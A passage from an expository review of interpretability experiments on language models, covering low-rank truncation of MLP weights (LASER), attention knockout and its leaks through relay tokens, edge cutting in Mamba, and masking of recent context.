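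They explain how one matrix can hold both kinds of information by analysing a still simpler case, a single matrix that maps each input token to an answer. With two inputs and a noise token, training from zero always produces a matrix made of two parts. One part, of strength $\beta_1$, separates the two inputs. The other, of strength $\beta_2$, treats both inputs alike and pushes them towards the noise. The scores for either input are

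$$\text{correct: } \beta_1 + \beta_2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\beta_1 + \beta_2, \qquad \text{noise: } -2\beta_2$$

If the noise probability is 0.3 and training has reached $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = -0.72$, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.70 and the noise 0.30, as in the data. The matrix's two parts have singular values of about 6 and 2.5, so truncating it to rank one removes the smaller part, which produces the noise. The scores become 3, −3 and 0, and the correct answer's probability rises to 0.95. Chen and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 1 with longer training, for noise probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4.

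With more tokens, the noise association still occupies a single term, but that term need not have the smallest singular value, in which case truncation would discard something else first. This may partly explain why truncation helped the trained model so little, though a whole transformer also has other matrices that can store the noise. Either way, attention can store an association when the architecture has no other place for it.

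### LASER in larger models

Sharma and colleagues first applied LASER to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on CounterFact, a dataset of factual prompts such as one asking for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Truncating one MLP matrix raised accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 percent with no further training. Truncating MLPs hurt performance in early layers but began to help from around layer 20 of 28. Truncating attention matrices made little difference.

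Sharma and colleagues searched about 500 candidate truncations, covering nine levels of truncation for each of two matrices in 28 MLPs. They picked the best on a fifth of the data and measured accuracy on the rest, so the gain isn't just overfitting to the test questions. But because they selected the most helpful truncation, the gain is weak evidence of what a typical MLP does.

Truncating an MLP matrix made the model slightly worse at what it had learned in training, as in the noisy recall task. Its perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss in nats) on its training data rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on the matrix.

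The gains came mostly on facts that are rare in the training data. On questions that only the truncated model answered correctly, the intact model often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues also tested the model with only the terms that LASER discards. It produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language in place of French. They suggest that the matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which cancel out and leave a generic word. If so, the discarded terms contain wrong facts as well as word-pair statistics, and the remaining terms may contain correct facts.

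### "Madrid is located in"

In the clearest example, Chen and colleagues gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in". They truncated the input matrix of the MLP in the last of the model's 16 layers, keeping 1.25 percent of the rank, or 25 of 2,048 terms.

| | "the" | "Spain" | "a" | "southern" | "northern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Last MLP truncated | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

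The probability of "Spain" rises partly because probabilities sum to one, so when "the" and "a" fall, the other words must rise in total. If those words had kept their relative sizes, each would have grown by a factor of 2.25, taking "Spain" to 0.18. "Southern" and "northern" did grow by about that much (1.9 and 2.2), but "Spain" grew by 3.8. So the discarded terms were raising the generic words and also lowering "Spain" relative to the other place words.

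As in the two-layer model, no attention layer or MLP comes after the truncated MLP, so self-repair can't explain the result. The support for "Spain" came either from the residual stream before the last MLP or from the 25 remaining terms, both of which were part of the intact model. The intact model answers "Spain" when the prompt is reworded as "Madrid is located in the country of", which also suggests that the support was already there.

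The MLP may well have been competing with another MLP rather than blocking a route based on context. Chen and colleagues count this example as reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in", but the answer isn't in the prompt, and the link between Madrid and Spain is also a stored association. Meng and colleagues' severing experiments suggest that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts of this kind, and Chen and colleagues left those layers intact.

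Sentences like Li and Janson's, about Mary and John at the store, are a better test of how a model uses context, because it can get the right name only from the prompt. Across 100 such sentences, Pythia-1B at training step 14,000 gave the right name 2.3 times the probability of "the". Truncating the MLP in layer 11 raised the ratio to 12.3. Five later layers could respond to this change, so some of the improvement may have come from them.

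### The order in which Pythia learns

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so Chen and colleagues could check whether it also learns the simple association first. On the sentences about Mary and John, Pythia-1B consistently predicted "the" between steps 10 and 1,000. The right name began to gain on "the" around step 500 and overtook it after step 2,000, which is also when truncation started to help. Predictions for the Madrid prompt changed in the same order. By step 14,000, truncation raised the ratio of "Spain" to "the" from 0.16 to 11.3.

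The researchers then tried 30 prepositions, alone and at the end of longer sentences. In three sizes of Pythia, "the" became one of the top predictions after about ten steps.

This matches the two-layer model, but it isn't strong evidence for the gradient-noise explanation. "The" is the most common word in English, so a model that had learned only word frequencies, and nothing about prepositions, would show the same early rise. The effect of truncation is better evidence that late MLPs promote "the" in the trained model, though it doesn't explain how they learned to.

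### What the improvement leaves open

An MLP that promotes a stored association may also do other work, as results from the two-layer model suggest. When Chen and colleagues dropped its first MLP instead of its second, the model predicted the noise token with high probability. So the route to the target depended on the first MLP, either for information or because the second attention layer couldn't work with the altered input. In a version with a linear layer in place of the second MLP, dropping either that layer or the first MLP improved the predictions, and dropping the first MLP helped more. Where the noise association ended up therefore depended on the architecture, even though the task was the same.

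Results on harder problems are also mixed. Chen and colleagues truncated one late MLP in each of three models and tested them on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after truncation.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
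| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation helps by removing spurious associations. But truncation lowered all three models' accuracy when the prompt contained four or eight examples, so the discarded terms were also contributing something useful. Perhaps a single example is too little to establish what kind of answer to give, and truncation happens to shift the model's predictions toward the right kind. Eight examples would establish this without truncation, so truncating would only do harm.

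A follow-up to LASER proposes something similar. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, wanted to avoid the long search over layers. They compute how the loss $L$ would change if each singular value grew slightly,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^{\top} G\, v_i$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. A large negative value would ordinarily mean that raising $\sigma_i$ lowers the loss, but they read it as a sign that the term should go, and their method tests only the matrices that score highest on this measure. Whatever the measure captures, it often picked out the matrix that the full search had chosen.

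Sreeram and colleagues needed only a hundred examples to rank the matrices and compare truncations. They conclude that truncation mainly adapts the model to a dataset's format, meaning its phrasing and style of answer, because format is what a hundred examples have in common. This evidence is indirect, since a hundred examples might be enough to choose among a few dozen candidates whatever the reason for the gain. But the conclusion fits the Madrid prompt well. The intact Pythia-1B completes the prompt as "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", which names the right country but the wrong part of it. A test that scores only the next token counts "the" as a mistake. After truncation, the model names the country immediately.

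The gains also depend heavily on the search for a good truncation. On a small dataset that tests logic and reading comprehension, GPT-J scored 37.1 percent, and standard LASER raised this to 38.3 percent. Sreeram and colleagues reached 62.9 percent by dividing each matrix into blocks of rows and truncating the blocks separately. But standard LASER reached 62.6 percent when they chose the truncation using 100 random examples instead of the first fifth of the dataset, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of the blocks came from choosing a better truncation.

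More recent work mostly uses these methods for compression. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) extends LASER to blocks of weights with more than two dimensions and chooses a separate rank for each layer. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) deletes individual features from selected MLPs and leaves attention intact. Compression aims to shrink a model while keeping its performance, so a success mainly shows that the model can perform well without the deleted weights, and isn't evidence that those weights were competing with another route.

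### Copying can depend on MLPs too

If attention alone handled the context, ablating an MLP should do little harm to copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small models on a synthetic copying task, zeroing the strongest induction head in each model and, separately, the whole MLP in the same layer. The intact models score between −11 and −18, and a positive change means worse copying. The last column compares the induction head with 24 randomly chosen heads, in standard deviations.

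| Model | Change without the head | Change without the MLP | Head against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Ablating the MLP did more harm in five of the eight models, so Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction heads contribute to copying, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

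The table is weaker evidence for the MLPs than that count suggests. In the same five models, removing the induction head did no more harm than removing a random head, probably because other heads could do the same job, so the table compares the MLP in those models with a head the model didn't need. In the three models where the head clearly mattered, it mattered more than the MLP, and Pythia-410M copied better without the MLP. Most of the changes are also small relative to scores of around −12.

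MLP ablation has its largest effect in Pythia-70M, but removing random heads also has a large effect there, so the model may simply be fragile. Saldaña Ulloa did not compare each MLP with randomly chosen MLPs, which would have helped to settle this. He also replaced outputs only with zeros, and zeroing a whole MLP removes far more than zeroing one head. Still, MLP ablation made copying worse in seven of the eight models, which suggests that MLPs do more than supply associations that compete with the context.

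### Bypassing attention reduces memorisation

There is also evidence against the other half of the division, the claim that attention only handles context. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested whether models could still reproduce passages from their training data with attention disabled in one layer.

They didn't set the attention output to zero, because that made the models produce gibberish. Instead they made every position attend only to itself, so that each head computes

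$$\text{head}(i) = x_i W_{OV}$$

The layer still adds a familiar kind of vector to the residual stream, but it moves no information between positions. The MLPs stay in place.

Menta and colleagues used two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, and for each family collected 15,000 passages that the models had largely memorised. The GPT-Neo models received 150 tokens of a passage and had to reproduce the next 50 exactly, while the Pythia models received 32 and had to reproduce the next 32. Bypassing attention in an early layer destroyed both recitation and general ability. In the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers, it greatly reduced recitation but hardly affected scores on standard benchmarks. The larger Pythia models lost less of their recitation than the smaller ones.

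Small errors on individual tokens can greatly reduce the rate of exact recitation. If the bypass left each token with a 98 percent chance of being right, the model would reproduce all 50 tokens only 36 percent of the time, while its score on a multiple-choice benchmark might not change. Menta and colleagues therefore also counted how many individual tokens matched, and that measure fell too.

They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation. But they never removed an MLP for comparison, a limitation they acknowledge, so the experiment can't show that attention contributes more than the MLPs. The late attention layers might store parts of the passages in their weights, much as Elhage and colleagues' attention-only models stored the link between "Israel" and "Knesset". But a model also has to use the prefix to identify the passage and its current place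 in it, and only attention can bring that information to the last position. Even if the MLPs stored the text, bypassing a late attention layer could stop the recitation by cutting off the information needed to look it up.

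## Cutting attention between chosen tokens

Menta and colleagues stopped every token in a layer from attending to any other. Attention knockout cuts only chosen attention edges. An edge is the link through which one token position (the query) takes information from an earlier one (the key) in a given layer. Experimenters use knockout to test whether a prediction depends on one token attending to another.

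### How to cut an edge

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the query positions. Often this is just the last token, where the model makes its prediction.
2. Choose the key positions that those queries may no longer read, such as the words of a name.
3. Choose a band of layers, and usually every head in them.
4. Add minus infinity to the attention score of each chosen pair.
5. Let the softmax turn the scores into weights, and run the rest of the model as usual.
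6. Compare the answer's probability with its probability in the intact model.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the score between query $i$ and key $j$. The attention weight is then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is minus infinity on a cut edge and 0 everywhere else. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, a cut edge gets no weight. Language models already use a mask like this to stop tokens from reading later ones, so the experimenter only has to add entries to it. The comparison in step 6 gives a total effect.

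The weights still have to sum to one, so the weight that the cut edge loses moves to the remaining keys. Take a head with three keys:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential of the score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Weight in the intact model | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Weight after cutting key 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

Both remaining weights grow by the same factor, 1/(1 − 0.665), or about 3. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) uses a denominator of the same form to estimate how far a word's score would fall if a head could no longer read the image.

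The cut therefore removes key 1's contribution and increases the weight on the other keys. Suppose that, per unit of attention weight, key 1 adds 2 to the correct answer's score, key 2 adds nothing, and key 3 subtracts 2. The intact head contributes 0.665 × 2 − 0.090 × 2 = 1.15. Removing key 1's share alone would lower the contribution to −0.18, but the cut also triples the weight on key 3, which lowers it to −0.54.

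This side effect is largest when the cut key had nearly all the weight. If it had 0.95, the cut multiplies the head's weight on every other token by 20. Heads often give that much weight to the first token of the prompt, whatever the token is. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) attributes this to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when the head has nothing to contribute, so the weight has to go somewhere harmless. The paper proves that such a sink is unavoidable in tasks where the model must gather context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. Cutting the edges to the first token moves this weight onto tokens that had almost none before.

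The choice of layers also matters. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, cuts attention edges in all layers to test whether the model needs a given edge at all. It also cuts them in a sliding window of neighbouring layers, because information blocked in a single layer can bypass that layer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses windows of four layers and adds a control. Because any cut changes the computation, it also cuts other kinds of edges in the same layers for comparison.

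### Two transfers in factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to find out when the last token receives the information a model needs to state a fact. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

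They cut the last token's attention either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, which express the relation. They did this in a band of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the band through the model. Cutting attention to the relation words did the most harm in earlier layers, where it lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent. Cutting attention to the subject did the most harm in the middle-to-upper layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60 percent. These falls are relative, so a 60 percent fall would take a probability from 0.50 to 0.20. Information from the relation words reached the last token before information from the subject, even in sentences where the subject came first.

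Part of the 60 percent fall in probability comes from cutting off the first token. Many prompts begin with the subject, so cutting the subject edges also cuts the edge to the first token. When Geva and colleagues left that token readable, the largest fall from cutting the subject was 40 percent. In GPT-J, the fall from cutting the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. The two peaks remained, so the first token affects the size of the transfers but not their order.

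The width of the band also matters, because cutting edges in only one layer can fail to reveal a transfer. In GPT-2 XL, cutting the relation edges one layer at a time made no significant difference, probably because the information crosses in several layers.

The prediction usually stayed the same as long as the prompt's last token could attend to the subject's final token, even if it couldn't attend to the rest of the subject. Blocking attention to the subject's final token typically lowered the prediction's probability by 50 to 100 percent. This makes sense because in the subject "Beats Music", "Music" comes after "Beats" and can collect information from it before the prompt's last token attends to either.

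Geva and colleagues found that the early MLPs add many facts about the subject at its position, but attention can do more than carry "Apple" from there to the end. They also examined the attention heads that delivered the answer. In 30 percent of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, they found a head whose own matrix $W_{OV}$ linked a token of the subject to the answer. (The check is approximate because it applies the matrix to plain token embeddings, not to the vectors the head actually reads.) Cutting an edge to the subject can therefore remove an association stored in the head as well as stop information from moving out of the subject's position.

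### How information gets around a cut

Geva and colleagues point out that a cut at one layer doesn't stop information that crossed in an earlier layer, which is one reason they used bands of layers. Even when the cut covers every layer, information can still pass through another token. If tokens A, B and C appear in that order and C can no longer read A, B can still read A in one layer and C can read B in a later one, making B a relay token.

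A deep model can do this in many ways. In a 36-layer model, the two steps through a single relay token could take place in any of 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of layers. The experimenter can block this route by cutting the edge from C to B as well, but that also removes whatever B itself contributes.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, which studied why vision-language models answer worse when the question comes before the image. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 image-question pairs with yes-or-no answers, and cut attention from the answer position to one stretch of the prompt in all 36 layers. The table shows the change in accuracy.

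| Edges cut from the answer position | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy of the intact model) | 0.576 | 0.588 |
| To the question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| To the image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| To a random stretch of text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

When the question came after the image, cutting the attention edges to the question lowered accuracy from 0.588 to 0.532. Cutting a random stretch of the same size lowered it by only 0.008, which is good evidence that the intact model used the direct link. The 5.6-point drop doesn't measure the question's full contribution or show that the model can do without it, because the question is still in the prompt. Abhinandan and colleagues explain that the punctuation and answer instructions after the question can attend to it and pass its content on.

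The remaining accuracy of 0.532 doesn't measure how much information the relay tokens carry either. If guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, the intact model beat guessing by only 0.088, and the cut removed nearly two-thirds of that margin. The experiment also doesn't show whether the answer position already used the relay tokens in the intact model or only after the direct link was cut.

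When the question came last, cutting the edges to the image had zero effect in the table, but this doesn't show that the model answered without using the image. The question tokens come after the image, so they can attend to it and pass on its information. When the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to the question and may pass on its information in the same way. Abhinandan and colleagues found that the question did change the image tokens' vectors in that order. The table supports only the narrower claim that the order of the prompt determines which part the answer position attends to directly.

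Relay tokens also matter when researchers try to fix a model. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL questions about one image while also showing it five irrelevant images, which made it less accurate. An existing remedy blocks attention between images. Applied in layers 9 to 17, it corrected 10 percent of the failures but spoiled 57 percent of the answers that had been right. Blocking attention from the text to the irrelevant images in the same layers corrected 47 percent and spoiled only 5 percent. The position that produces the answer gave over 90 percent of its attention to text, so the question tokens were probably relaying the distracting content. This second cut made the model more accurate, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

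### When one edge carries the answer

Some models have no relay to use instead, so a single cut can be decisive. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart.

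In the harder versions of the task, with 20 to 40 bracket types, the second layer's head put over 98 percent of its attention weight on the correct opening bracket. Cutting that edge lowered accuracy by 0.967, from almost perfect to about 0.03, roughly what guessing among the bracket types would achieve. Cutting a random edge lowered accuracy by 0.014.

The control is weaker than it looks because a random edge in this head has almost no weight. Cutting the correct edge makes the remaining weights more than 50 times as large, so the head copies from the wrong brackets. The collapse may therefore result partly from false information as well as missing information. Either way, no other route in these models could make up for the cut.

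A linear readout of the model's vectors, or probe, could also estimate how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67, and more weakly how far apart two brackets were in the nesting (0.35). Removing the residual stream directions that held this information hardly affected the model's accuracy, as long as the researchers removed only a few. They conclude that the model represents depth and distance but depends much more on the one attention edge.

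Another of their tests complicates this, because removing the same kind of direction from the query and key vectors lowered the weight on the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. The head seems to use this information to find the bracket. Timing may explain the difference, since the probes read the output of the final block, and removing a direction there is too late to change the attention weights.

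Trained models also don't all use the same edge. One model, trained from a different random start, found the matching bracket in its first layer. In a task where a verb must agree with its subject, cutting the edge from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth also used its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers cut the edge in both layers. Someone who had tested only the second layer of that model might have concluded that it could do the task without attending to the subject.

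### What an edge carries

A cut can show that the model uses a link without showing what information passes along it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, separated the two with an arithmetic task. Their models receive a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must give the digit of $N$ at that position when written in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

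For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The formula suggests computing $B^D$ first, then dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder. Three 10-layer transformers learned the task almost perfectly, and linear probes at the token for $D$ recovered both $B^D$ and $N/B^D$ with high accuracy. These results suggest that the models computed the quotient there and sent it to the output, but this interpretation should be treated with caution because the probes also did well on untrained networks.

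Darade and Thorat then stopped the two output positions from reading the token for $D$. They started from either the first layer or the last and added layers one by one.

| Layers in which the outputs cannot read $D$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All (0–9) | 32.06% |

Relay tokens can't explain the 32 percent that remains at the end, because the outputs come directly after $D$ in these prompts. That 32 percent must come from $N$ and $B$ alone. Numbers below 1,000 have only a few digits in most bases, so a guess that ignores $D$ is often right.

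The sweep from the last layer suggests that reading $D$ early is nearly enough, since accuracy stays at 91 percent with only layers 0 and 1 open. But the sweep from the first layer shows that the model can often answer correctly from later reads alone, since accuracy is still 73 percent with those two layers closed. Both sweeps are needed to show this overlap between early and later reads.

To find out what the link carries, Darade and Thorat patched it. They ran the model on a second prompt, the donor, and computed a key $k_D$ and a value $v_D$ from its vector at the token for $D$. In the original prompt, they let only the output positions use these donor versions:

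$$s_{iD} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_D^{\text{donor}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{contribution to head}(i) = a_{iD}\, v_D^{\text{donor}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at output position $i$, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Everything else in the run came from the original prompt. Unlike a cut, this substitution gives the head an input it could have received in normal use.

When the donor differed from the original prompt only in $N$, or only in $B$, all the answers stayed correct for the original prompt. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84 percent switched to the donor's answer. Since the quotient depends on both $N$ and $B$, the link must have carried which digit to report rather than the quotient that the probes had found.

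Patching layer 1 alone switched 68 percent of the answers on average, while 25 percent stayed with the original. Later layers could still read the true $D$, so the unchanged answers are some evidence that these later reads affect the answer even when the early link is open. However, the three models varied widely, with between 43 and 81 percent of answers switched.

The experiment rules out only the idea that the token for $D$ computes the quotient and passes it on. Darade and Thorat don't claim that the model never computes the quotient. The output positions also read $N$ and $B$ from their own tokens, and might combine them with $D$ to compute it.

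### When the cut itself does damage

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) used knockout on a larger scale. They gave 21 language models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.26 percent accuracy when the passage came first and 54.54 percent when it came last. Ok and Lee suspected that the answer options need to attend to the passage, which they can't do if it comes after them. To test this, they kept the passage first but cut every attention edge from the options to the passage.

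| Accuracy (%) | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE-M | RACE-H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 39.08 | 94.16 | 74.32 | 69.48 | 69.26 |
| Passage first, edges cut | 30.47 | 60.94 | 39.52 | 38.89 | 42.46 |
| Passage last | 32.94 | 86.89 | 49.57 | 48.76 | 54.54 |

The average fell to 42.46 percent, which fits the hypothesis, but the drop is larger than the hypothesis explains. The options can't attend to the passage when it comes last either, yet those prompts score 12 points higher. Ok and Lee also found that putting the passage last gives nearly the same accuracy as leaving it out, so the models with cut edges did worse than models given no passage. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they scored 26 points lower than with the passage-last prompts, even though the models could evidently answer most of these questions from stored knowledge.

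So part of the fall must come from the cut itself. The passages average about 70 to 300 tokens, and removing that many keys at once can shift a lot of attention weight onto the rest. If the cut stretch includes the first token of the prompt, the options also lose access to the token where heads put their unused weight. The cut is also incomplete, because the question sits between the passage and the options and can pass information from one to the other. The disruption makes the fall larger and the leak makes it smaller, and their effects can't be separated in the 26.8-point fall.

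Ok and Lee's tests in the other direction are more convincing because they improve the model's accuracy. With the passage last, they replaced the options' vectors in the middle and later layers with vectors from a passage-first run, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points without any intervention inside the model. These gains close roughly 40 and 56 percent of the gap between the two orders. Models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, showed almost no gap. The explanation is therefore well supported, but the knockout probably overstates how much of the gap it accounts for.

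### Cutting an edge in Mamba

Mamba, a state-space model, has no softmax and no stored table of attention scores to mask. Each layer updates a running state as it reads the text. Simplified, the state $h_t$ and the output $y_t$ at token $t$ are

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t c_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $c_t$ is the layer's processed input at that token and the model computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the text. Working backwards through the updates, the part of the output at token $q$ that comes from $c_k$ at an earlier token $k$ is

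$$C_q \left( A_q A_{q-1} \cdots A_{k+1} \right) B_k\, c_k$$

This term resembles an attention edge, and an experimenter can calculate and subtract it. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* and found that the model could often still use information from token $k$ when copying text or recalling facts.

The reason is that, within each layer, Mamba blends each token with the three before it and applies a nonlinear function before updating the state. Information about token $k$ is therefore also in $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$, so the next three tokens can pass it on within the same layer. The nonlinear function makes it hard to calculate how much of each comes from token $k$.

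They settled for a less precise method, which replaces the chosen token's input to the blending step with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They did this in a window of ten layers, hiding the token from every later one. On 700 facts, hiding the relation in the early-to-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50 percent. Hiding the subject also lowered it, in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. This resembles the two transfers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the method can't show whether the last token itself needed the information or some token in between did.

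Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to cutting single edges by setting the term between two tokens to zero in nine layers at a time. They tested the original Mamba and Mamba-2, whose layers can be read more directly as attention without a softmax. On 672 facts that all their models knew, cutting the last token's edges to the subject in the later-middle layers lowered the answer's probability in every model, including GPT-2. The method can therefore detect a real dependence on the subject. But information can still leak through neighbouring tokens, so a cut that has no effect is weaker evidence that the edge is unused in Mamba than in a transformer.

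The pattern was different for the relation. The last token depended on it in the earliest layers of GPT-2 but only in later layers of the Mamba models. The Mamba result seems to conflict with the early effect that Sharma, Atkinson and Bau found, but they hid the relation from all later tokens, not just the last. Perhaps the tokens in between use the relation in earlier layers than the last token does.

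Endy and colleagues also found that cutting the first token had little effect in the Mamba models, unlike in GPT-2. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, the equivalent of attention concentrates increasingly on the first token in deeper layers. The two findings are compatible because Mamba has no softmax, so the weight on a cut edge disappears instead of moving to other tokens.

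When Endy and colleagues cut the edges from the last token to itself in the final nine layers of the original Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained. Those edges may have been suppressing the answer, as the late MLP did in the prompt about Madrid, or cutting them may have pushed the model into a state where its probabilities no longer mean much. Cutting the same edges on prompts that the model normally gets wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

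## Hiding the most recent context

The knockout experiments so far cut edges to tokens with a particular role, such as the subject of a sentence or a question about an image. An experimenter can also choose edges by distance and cut those to the last few tokens, whatever their role. Recent words usually give the best clues to the next one, so when the model can see them, it can be hard to tell whether it could also have made its prediction from earlier text.

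### The mask, and when it leaks

The mask lets position $i$ read itself and every position before $i-w$, but none of the $w$ positions in between. In the notation of attention knockout,

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j = i \text{ or } j < i-w \\ -\infty & \text{if } i-w \le j < i \end{cases}$$

Position $i$ can still attend to itself because its residual stream already contains the current token. Setting $w = 0$ gives ordinary attention, while setting $w$ to the length of the text makes every position attend only to itself, a restriction that Menta and colleagues imposed in single layers.

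Take the text "Mary saw Tom and then Mary", with $w = 2$:

| Position | Token | May read | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | 1 | none |
| 2 | saw | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Tom | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | and | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | then | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Mary | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5 |

Position 6 can't read "and" or "then" directly, and no other token can relay information from them, as often happens when a direct path is cut. Information in these models moves only forward, so information from "and" and "then" can reach only position 4 or later. Apart from itself, position 6 reads only positions 1, 2 and 3, which come before both words and therefore contain nothing about them, however many layers the model has.

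The argument fails if even one layer is unmasked. Suppose layer 1 is unmasked and every later layer is masked. In layer 1, position 6 attends to "and" and "then" and adds information from them to its own residual stream, where the later masks can't remove it.

It is also hard to guess which layers could safely be left unmasked. A post in Google DeepMind's series on factual recall reports that early layers partly specialise in processing recent tokens, so a mask that began halfway up the model would miss much of that processing. But later layers attend to nearby text too. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B attend while the model processes novels. Excluding attention to sink tokens, 48 to 57 percent of the remaining attention went to the current token and the 64 before it, in both early and late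 layers.

Even with a complete mask, the model can sometimes infer hidden tokens from the current one. If the current token is "Obama", the model can guess that the token before it was "Barack".

### Masking one position or all of them

To keep hidden tokens from influencing one prediction, the experimenter only has to apply the mask at the position where the model makes that prediction. Applying the mask at every position lets the experimenter score a whole text in one run, but also changes how the model processes the distant text.

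In the example, an induction head at the final "Mary" (position 6) should find the first "Mary" and predict "saw". This requires position 2 to have recorded its preceding token, but a mask at every position stops position 2 from reading position 1. The usual copying mechanism therefore fails, even though position 6 can read both the first "Mary" and "saw".

Masking recent context at every position could do considerable damage, because it disables all the heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, ablated just the three heads that attended most to the preceding token in a 12-layer transformer with 92 million non-embedding parameters. On tokens that the model could have copied from more than 64 positions back, the loss rose by 0.300 nats, compared with 0.018 for control heads.

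In Kim's evaluation text, 19.3 percent of tokens completed a two-token sequence that had first appeared more than 64 positions earlier. With $w = 64$ and only the scored position masked, the model would still have the current token and the earlier occurrence, which is all an induction head needs.

### Hiding distant text is different

A sliding window does the opposite and lets each position read only the nearest tokens. This hides much less than it seems to, because information can travel further with each layer. Suppose each position in the example may read itself and the two positions before it. In layer 1, position 4 reads position 2. In layer 2, position 6 reads position 4 and can pick up information about "saw", which is outside its own window. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) gives the general rule that after $l$ layers with a window of $w$ tokens, the reach is $lw$.

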